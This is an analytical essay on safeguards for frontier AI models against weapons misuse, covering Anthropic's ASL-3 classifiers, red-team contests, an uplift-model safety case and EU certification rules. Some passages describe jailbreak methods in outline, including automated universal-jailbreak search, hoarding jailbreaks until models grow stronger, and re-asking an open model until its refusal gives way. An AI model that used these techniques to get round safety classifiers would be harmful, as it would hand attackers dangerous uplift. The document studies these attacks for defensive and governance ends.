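The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*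 (2025), the company did not know whether Claude Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the standard as a precaution.

ASL-3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk, so it took this phrase to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use the weapons ASL-3 covers, and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledges that a stricter reader could demand protection against every route, or safeguards that never fail. No existing safeguard would meet that demand. Anthropic's own reading is loose enough that a developer can satisfy it with almost any serious effort.

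After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that a non-expert would need to ask the model dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a trick that extracts a single answer wouldn't be enough. The safeguards therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, especially those that still produce detailed, accurate answers. Anthropic provisionally left out attackers who could get what they need in a short session, and says it can't be confident about how likely such attackers are.

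### Six layers on top of refusal training

Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds six layers to that training.

| Layer | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Separate AI models read the user's messages and Claude's answers, and block harmful ones | A new kind of jailbreak |
| Offline monitoring | Stronger classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks | The first harmful answers, which the user has already read |
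| Vetted exemptions | Staff check an organisation before lifting the classifiers for it | A dishonest or hacked customer |
| Bug bounty | Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak | A finder who keeps it or sells it elsewhere |
| Threat intelligence | Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys | Anything that attackers share privately |
| Rapid response | Staff adjust the classifiers, often within one to ten days | A flaw that requires a new design, which takes weeks or months |

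Anthropic calls the real-time classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden uses. At launch they covered only biological weapons.

Most of the other layers are meant to find jailbreaks and limit how long they work. To fix a reported jailbreak quickly, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it and trains a new classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 recorded prompts, training on the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, though deployment could add days. The fix also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in one difficult biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

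Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Whether that holds depends on how often new ones appear. If each stays usable for *D* days and a new one appears every *N* days, attackers have one for *D*/*N* of the time.

| Time to notice and fix a jailbreak | New ones at most every … for one day in ten | New ones at most every … for one day in five |
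|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 5 days |
| 5 days | 50 days | 25 days |
| 10 days | 100 days | 50 days |

If attackers start finding jailbreaks five times as fast, Anthropic has to fix them five times as fast to maintain the same level of security.

### What the red-teaming measured

The main figures come from a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader told them how complete each answer was. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50 hours.

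That average leaves out everyone who failed. If each of the other 335 participants had given up after five hours (an invented figure), participants would have spent about 1,875 hours in total, or nearly 470 per success. A lone attacker who doesn't know whether they have the talent therefore faces worse odds than "50 hours" suggests. But only one person has to succeed if they then publish the method.

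The contestants also had feedback from a grader, which a criminal might lack. They needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question, and a novice working alone may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Anthropic argues that jailbreaks usually make the answers worse. In total, across the eight questions, the contestants' answers contained about 69% as many of the expected details as an unguarded model's. But contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had no reason to improve it, and on one question they did slightly better than the unguarded model.

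A small trial supports the argument more directly. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience, in three groups of eight, to write a plan for a biological task. People with an unguarded model did significantly better than people with only the internet, but people who used an expert's jailbreak on a guarded model did not. However, a trial with groups this small can easily miss a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the answers as much.

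### The tested classifiers were not the deployed ones

The biggest weakness in this evidence, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the contestants attacked earlier classifiers than the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to let more harmless requests through, and either change could make them easier to get past. The contest questions were also about chemical weapons, while the deployed classifiers dealt with biological ones. Attackers had little experience with classifiers in early 2025, and Anthropic expected attackers to adapt.

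The same thing had happened in an earlier study, in which 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that this prototype refused too many harmless requests, and that the company tested a more usable version on synthetic attacks instead.

To connect the old results to the new system, Anthropic ran recorded and automatically generated attacks against the classifiers it planned to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples built from known jailbreak techniques. Of a set of attacks from an earlier bounty, 1.7% got through, down from 6.9% with the previous system. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a good score against fixed attacks can mean little.

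Before launch, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne in which people attacked the new classifiers, paired with an older Claude model. Participants found several jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it had effective fixes for all of them. It didn't publish how many hours it took to find them, so the detailed figures on attackers' effort describe a system that customers never used.

### What would make Anthropic reconsider

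Anthropic promised to reassess its conclusion at least once a year. It also listed developments to watch for in between:

- Highly effective universal jailbreaks become publicly available, or turn out to be worth more on the black market than the bounty pays.
- Attackers need less time with a model to do harm, or more people become capable of trying.
- The classifiers miss topics that they should cover.
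- Access keys leak from organisations with exemptions.
- One of the company's products turns out to lack the classifiers or another layer.

If such a change could seriously weaken the company's argument, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer must also go through the list before Anthropic releases a significantly different model, puts a model into a new kind of product, or offers a new form of access that makes the safeguards harder to enforce.

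Anthropic's monitoring covers more than the retest triggers in PCI DSS or the EU's product scheme, because Anthropic also watches the market for jailbreaks. That is a sensible way to follow attackers' progress, because sellers would probably have to lower their prices if jailbreaks became easier to find.

None of the triggers has a numerical threshold, so an outsider can't tell when one has been met. For example, Anthropic would consider costly measures if public jailbreaks became available "far more frequently" than it expected. It describes its possible responses as examples, not commitments. The list of triggers also omits the release of an AI model that is better at writing jailbreaks.

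### Expert time rises, then machines take over

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of several leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older system's protections against biological misuse with a publicly known method. Breaking the newer system's took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new method.

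Even so, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which weakens Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks make answers less accurate. The improvement was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute (Davies, 2025), reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. The institute thinks a system's resistance depends mostly on how much the company invests in its defences.

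Anthropic had meanwhile rebuilt its classifiers. In the new design, a low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the new design with the old one.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
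| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a bounty programme | None in 1,700 hours |

In those 1,700 hours, testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the new design, reports that no other system its researchers tested did as well. The low cost also matters, because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to keep a safeguard that adds 1% to its computing bill than one that adds 24%.

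This record didn't settle the matter for long. On 17 February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers had already found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards, and that the company used these findings to improve them.

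Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did better. Anthropic reported that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. After an independent test in July, FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes this as "not a certificate of safety". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change on 7 August that made those safeguards interrupt users about 85% less often. FAR.AI tested the model before this change, so its result can't show whether the change made the model easier to jailbreak.

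In October Anthropic (2026) reported that its automated attacker had overtaken the people in its bounty programme. The company compared them on eight questions for each of three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The results only rank the attacks against each other, so they don't show how many were universal jailbreaks.

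Criminals may not be able to copy this automated search soon, because Anthropic can attack its own classifiers as often as it likes, while an outsider risks losing their account. But the British institute had automated such a search eight months earlier, so developers aren't the only ones who can do it. A figure such as 50 hours of skilled human work is no longer a good measure of what an attacker needs. The same tool also helps the defence, because Anthropic can now test a new classifier thoroughly in two days without waiting for a bounty to attract enough talent.

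### Eleven months without classifiers

The most serious known failure was a gap in coverage, not a jailbreak. Anthropic pays people through outside firms to converse with its models and rate the answers. Its biological weapons classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when the company introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

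A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so offline monitoring couldn't find the problem either. The outside firms, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers, and many of those firms lacked the means to screen out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. In effect, 50,000 people had the kind of exemption Anthropic was supposed to grant only after checking each customer by hand.

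Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the past, although it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that similar gaps had become more likely.

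Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this, because they weren't running. The 2025 plan included the right check, an inventory of where each safeguard was active. But in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not count the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could occur. It has now raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

Monitoring has worked better on ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. These cases can show that monitoring catches some attackers, but not what share of them it catches.

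### From a standard to periodic risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and to add a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. Each report must explain where the company's practice departed from the previous report. The August correction shows what this reporting can achieve, since certificate holders rarely announce that their last certificate was too generous.

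Anthropic's promise became weaker. In 2025 it tied deployment to an acceptable level of risk. Now it promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as the originals, and says it can't give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". This is honest, and close to the Common Criteria board's position that certificates are technically valid only when issued. But "as robust as the original" is ambiguous, because a classifier that would have stopped the attackers of 2025 as well as the original did might still fail against automated attacks in 2026.

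The policy also provides for outside review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy requires this review only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A report on weapons safeguards may therefore not get an outside review.

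According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review since April 2026. The Next Web reported that the trust hadn't requested one by mid-August. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

### Can a developer judge its own standard?

Critics object that Anthropic sets the standard, interprets it and can change it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in the August report but leaves its conclusions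 unchanged.

The best evidence for the objection is that Anthropic changed the wording of its policy. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but in May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. Three months later, according to The Next Web, the company reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a certifier that changed the pass mark shortly before a product might have failed would have to justify the change to somebody.

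Anthropic also decides what counts as a failure. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the published examples didn't show a jailbreak of its safety systems. That may well be correct, but there was no independent party to confirm it.

Anthropic answers that the danger depends on the whole industry, and that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It treats outside review of such reports as an experiment because, it says, no established organisations or procedures exist for it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led the rewrite, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that all developers of the most capable models should answer to a government agency with authority to act on their test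 results.

The point about competitors is a good reason not to promise that AI will be safe whatever other companies do, but it hardly justifies a company judging its own safeguards, since an outside test doesn't require rivals to cooperate. FAR.AI ran such a test on four companies' models, and Anthropic already lets British and American government testers attack its systems. Anthropic could ask them to publish how many hours they spent and which version they attacked.

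Testers who saw only the public product would have missed the contractor gap, though, because finding it required access to the company's internal systems. Outside audit schemes would need that access too. In its October update, Anthropic said it had committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support such work.

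## A safety case that is updated while the model is in use

Anthropic's triggers have no numerical thresholds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate one. Its six authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this example, a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. The evidence has to show that the added harm will stay below this threshold for the next month, and that the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise. A developer that needed three months to react would need evidence covering three months.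 The paper calls the choice of one month arbitrary, but the safety case includes the developer's response time in its claim, which no certificate discussed so far does.

The case covers only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer needs separate expert evidence that the assistant doesn't add serious risk by any other route.

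### Paying people to defeat the safeguards

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need, and keep it from the staff who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer the requests. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The developer records how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled after a given time.

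Some red-teamers are contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, and others are members of the public in a bounty programme. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for success, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them are allowed to own shares in the company, because a shareholder gains if the product launches on time. They can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

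Bans would interrupt the test, so red-teamers keep their accounts and the developer adds time to their score for each ban they would have received. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust this time for illegal methods the team can't try.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, for months if necessary, and each new result updates the estimate. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in extreme cases, restricts access.

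### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues convert effort into harm with what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who invests time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the first case uses the success curve of the unguarded assistant, evidently a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for it.)

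The red-team results enter through the second calculation. A novice with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of looking for ways past them. The model assumes that the novice then knows as much as before but has spent longer:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

If getting past the safeguards takes a constant *c* days per request, every stage of the attempt takes *k* = 1 + *cQ* times as long.

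### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Suppose also that the time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *M* = 3 months, and that the chance of success after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/*S*), where a larger *S* means a harder task. If we ignore the two-week minimum, the integral reduces to *M*/(*M* + *S*).

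Let *S* be 597 months without the assistant and 27 months with an unguarded one. Novices make two requests a day, and red-teamers need 4.5 days to get each request past the safeguards. That makes *k* = 1 + 4.5 × 2 = 10, so the average chance of success is 3/(3 + 27 × 10), or 1.1%. The developer has promised to add no more than $50 million of expected harm a year.

| Situation | Extra time per request | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Harm the assistant adds |
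|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.5% | $10 million | – |
| Safeguards as tested | 4.5 days | 1.1% | $22 million | $12 million |
| After a new jailbreak | Half a day | 5.3% | $105 million | $95 million |
| Safeguards no longer work | None | 10% | $200 million | $190 million |

The assistant passes at release but fails badly after the new jailbreak. Anthropic's triggers don't include a number for when the developer must act, but working backwards from $50 million gives one. In this example, the developer must act before the time per request falls to 1.3 days.

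The example also shows why a figure such as the 50 hours in Anthropic's contest is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose every attacker could find a universal jailbreak in 50 hours and then use it for all later requests. Each would spend little more than a working week on it, and expected harm would fall only from $200 million to about $182 million a year. Most contestants never found one, which lowers the risk until somebody publishes a jailbreak that works. Safeguards slow attackers down much more if the developer keeps patching, because attackers then have to keep finding new jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours.

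### How long the developer has to respond

Harm rises gradually after a jailbreak appears, because attackers need time to use the model's answers. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by starting many attempts to cause harm at random times and having a universal jailbreak defeat the safeguards on a chosen day. With their example settings, risk passes the threshold three months later. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have two months to notice the jailbreak.

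In the worked example, if harm counts from the end of each attempt, the yearly rate *s* months after the jailbreak is

*R*(*s*) = *R*_new − (*R*_new − *R*_old) e^(−*s*(1/*M* + 1/*kS*)),

with *k* at its new value. The threshold is $60 million in total, because $10 million of harm would happen anyway. The jailbreak that cuts the cost to half a day gives the developer 53 days. If the safeguards stop working altogether, it has only 20 days, and a one-month response is too slow.

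A developer with these numbers couldn't honestly make the safety case until it responded faster or lowered the risk another way. Anthropic says it often fixes jailbreaks within one to ten days, which would be fast enough if it noticed them promptly.

The simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. But the paper's pseudocode also appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak, which would exaggerate the risk. If the published simulation did the same, the true warning time would be somewhat longer than three months.

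### Which inputs anyone has measured

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert guess |
| Damage per success | Expert guess |
| Time attackers will invest | Expert guess |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert guess |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Useful requests per day | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
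| Time to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurement, adjusted and extrapolated |

Only the last input is mainly a measurement, and it is a crude one. Davies, who co-wrote the paper, said in December 2025 that the time needed to attack a model is "a pretty rough metric" and that the institute was working on better ones.

The result depends as much on the experts' guesses as on the measurement. In the worked example, the assistant would exceed the threshold if the true number of attempts were 84 a year instead of 20, and experts could easily be wrong by that much about something so rare. Clymer and colleagues concede that their model is a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They recommend choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

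A developer that declares its safeguards adequate without a risk model has still guessed how many people will attempt misuse and how much damage they could do, and nobody can check those guesses. But the model's dollar figure deserves little trust. The model is more useful for comparing the damage before and after a new jailbreak, because an error in the number of attempts cancels out of the ratio.

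Human uplift trials, like the one Anthropic ran with 24 people, could replace some of the guesses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes another trial, from March 2026, that compared novices using several leading models with novices using ordinary internet search on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Such trials can improve the estimate of how much an assistant without safeguards adds to an attacker's abilities, although someone who can answer the questions may still be unable to carry out an attack.

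Trials can also test the model's assumptions, such as the assumption that a novice benefits from only a fixed number of requests a day. In laboratory studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices who interacted more with the AI model were more likely to succeed. The more capable novices may simply have asked more questions, but a developer should still assume a high daily number.

### What paid red-teamers may miss

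Red-teamers are meant to be better than novices at breaking safeguards, so the test should overstate the risk from a single attacker. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than the seven hours its own expert needed to break a well-defended system.

Far more people can attack a model once it is released, however. If each of 50 red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, the chance that at least one finds it is 39%. If each of 10,000 amateurs has a 0.01% chance, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and only one of them has to post it online for others to use it. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 combinations of techniques, but according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the model has had one that elicited help with cyberattacks.

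Under the safety case, the red team searches the internet for published jailbreaks. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. Neither measure helps if the finder keeps the jailbreak private.

The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that finders may have good reason to do so. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover, while waiting for a more capable model makes it more valuable. Suppose a saved jailbreak has an even chance of surviving every *h* months, and its value grows by its original amount every τ months, the time in which AI capabilities double. Its expected value after a wait of Δ months is

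*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ),

which is highest at Δ = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. The post takes 4.3 months for τ. If half of all saved jailbreaks stop working within three months, waiting gains the attacker almost nothing. If half survive a year, the best time to use one is 13 months from now.

How long jailbreaks keep working is crucial, and nobody outside the attackers' circle knows it. Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks rarely worked on other companies' models, which suggests that many would stop working when the model changes. The post also covers well-funded groups, which the safety case leaves out, though these groups could sell their jailbreaks to novices. Still, a drop in bounty submissions is weaker evidence than it looks, especially just before a much stronger model comes out. For that release, the developer should check that it can respond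 in time even if the safeguards fail completely.

### When AI speeds up the attackers

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how the automated search that AISI announced in February 2026 works. Normally a refusal doesn't show an attacker how close the attempt came. AISI's program garbles a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. It then improves the attack text while gradually removing the garbling. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

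Faster discovery of jailbreaks doesn't by itself defeat the safety case, because the simulation already includes the possibility that the safeguards fail overnight. But the developer has to respond more often, and a response that takes a month is useless if a new universal jailbreak appears every week.

AI could weaken the argument more by speeding up the rest of the attack. If AI agents let novices do everything in the worked example three times as fast, the 20 days of warning would shrink to less than a week. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't work for harm that somebody can cause within days or with a handful of requests, and leave that problem to future research. Some cyberattacks probably belong in this category.

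### Cutting off access to Fable 5

The last resort in the safety case is to restrict access, and Anthropic had to do so in June 2026. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on 1 July.

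A developer can therefore withdraw a model from all its users at once, which supports the most drastic step in the safety case. But the government forced the decision without an agreed estimate of the risk. Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while officials cited a trusted source. CNAS recommends a standing government process that would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other models and judge how serious it is. That would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long tasks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could obtain it.

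Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's level is based on the sum of scores for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Staff may raise that level but not lower it.

Staff can apply a scale like this within hours of a report, but it doesn't estimate harm because it omits the number of attackers. The uplift model takes longer to apply, but staff can use it to answer the question that divided Anthropic and the government: whether the danger justified withdrawing the AI model. A developer could use the scale to decide what to investigate first and the uplift model to decide whether to restrict access.

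### From principles to practice

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published shortly before the safety case, asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. It also recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence. The safety case follows the same steps, and its threshold gives the developer a definite reason to say that the evidence is no longer enough.

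In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI presents the proposal as one possible path and expects developers to adapt it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring how to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. Progress may be slow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, models and the ways people deploy them change so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data.

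### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any classifiers. Red-teaming can still show how weak the safeguards are, but the developer can't patch or withdraw copies on other people's computers. In the worked example, an open-weight assistant would add close to $190 million of expected harm per year from the start.

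The developer would need a different argument, such as that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous or that society can withstand the misuse. Clymer and colleagues leave such arguments out of their case but explain how to include them in the uplift model, by lowering the damage per success or the chance of success. In the example, better defences would have to cut the damage per success from $100 million to about $26 million before the developer could release the weights.

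Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards are useful. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of the open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. The results cover only cyber skills, but they suggest that good safeguards on a closed model give defenders roughly half a year to prepare.

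The uplift calculation becomes misleading once an equally capable open model is available. In the worked example, such a model, if unguarded, would raise the annual harm expected without the assistant from $10 million to $200 million. The closed assistant would then add no harm even if its developer removed every safeguard, so the safety case would succeed when the danger was greatest. Developers should therefore report total expected harm alongside uplift, and regulators should consider both.

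## Expiry dates and retesting rules for certifying AI systems

A developer that makes a safety case keeps its own evidence current. Outside bodies have also begun to certify AI systems, and their rules on expiry and retesting vary widely. The EU's AI Act provides for certificates for high-risk systems. AIUC, an insurance start-up, certifies AI agents. HITRUST, a US company best known for certifying data protection in healthcare, certifies the security of AI systems. Accredited certifiers check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Developers of the most capable models can sign a European code of practice that requires regular reports instead of certificates.

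| Scheme | What it covers | How long it lasts | What leads to a new test or report | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Up to four or five years | A substantial modification of the system | The certifier (a "notified body") |
| EU code of practice | A developer's report on its model | Six months, with exceptions | Anything that seriously undermines the developer's reasoning | No certificate, but the European Commission can restrict the model |
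| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing AI | Three years | Yearly surveillance audits | The certifier |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent as deployed | 12 months | The calendar, every three months | AIUC, which issues it |
| HITRUST | The security of a deployed AI system | One or two years | A serious breach or a significant change | HITRUST |

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 44*, the Act's rule on certificates, limits their validity to five years for systems covered by Annex I and four years for those covered by Annex III. Annex I lists EU product laws, so the five-year limit applies to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, hiring and access to essential services. A provider can have a certificate extended repeatedly, by up to the same limit each time, but each extension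 requires a re-assessment.

Most Annex III systems won't need a certificate. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring system assesses its own product, and only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. Even a biometrics company can assess its own system if it has applied the official European standards. Annex III also excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, including most of the selfie checks that iBeta and FIDO's laboratories test.

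In December 2026 the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, was in force by late July, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the requirements, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 43 and 44 are in section 5, so this delay does not cover them, but a notified body has no binding requirements to certify against until sections 1 to 3 apply. Some new prohibitions did start on 2 December 2026, as did transparency duties for older systems that generate synthetic media, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

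A four-year certificate issued on the first possible day could therefore last until December 2031.

### A new attack on an unchanged system

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Publishing a new way to fool a system doesn't modify the system, so the rule doesn't apply.

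A new attack can still cost the provider its certificate by a longer route:

1. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout its life, including against inputs designed to make the model err.
2. Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on the system in use and check that it still complies.
3. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must correct, disable or withdraw it immediately. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also inform the authorities and the notified body.
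4. Under Article 44, a notified body that finds that a system no longer complies must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal.

This works only if somebody discovers that the attack succeeds against the certified system, and the Act doesn't require anyone to try it. Notified bodies must periodically audit the provider's quality management, but retesting the system during those audits is optional. The EU's scheme for certified chips is a little stricter, since national authorities must sample certificates every year.

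Article 15 also does not specify how strong an attack the system must resist. It uses only the word "appropriate" and has no equivalent of the Common Criteria score for attack potential. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article. Until standards or courts define the expected attacker, a provider can argue that a new attack was more sophisticated than the law requires its system to withstand.

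The Act does require a full reassessment in one case where nothing suggests that the system has become less secure. If a notified body closes, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, provided that another body takes responsibility for them. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* requires the new body to fully assess the affected systems within that time. A published attack that works on similar products would be a much better reason to set such a deadline, and testing for that attack alone would take far less work.

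### When a frontier developer must update its report

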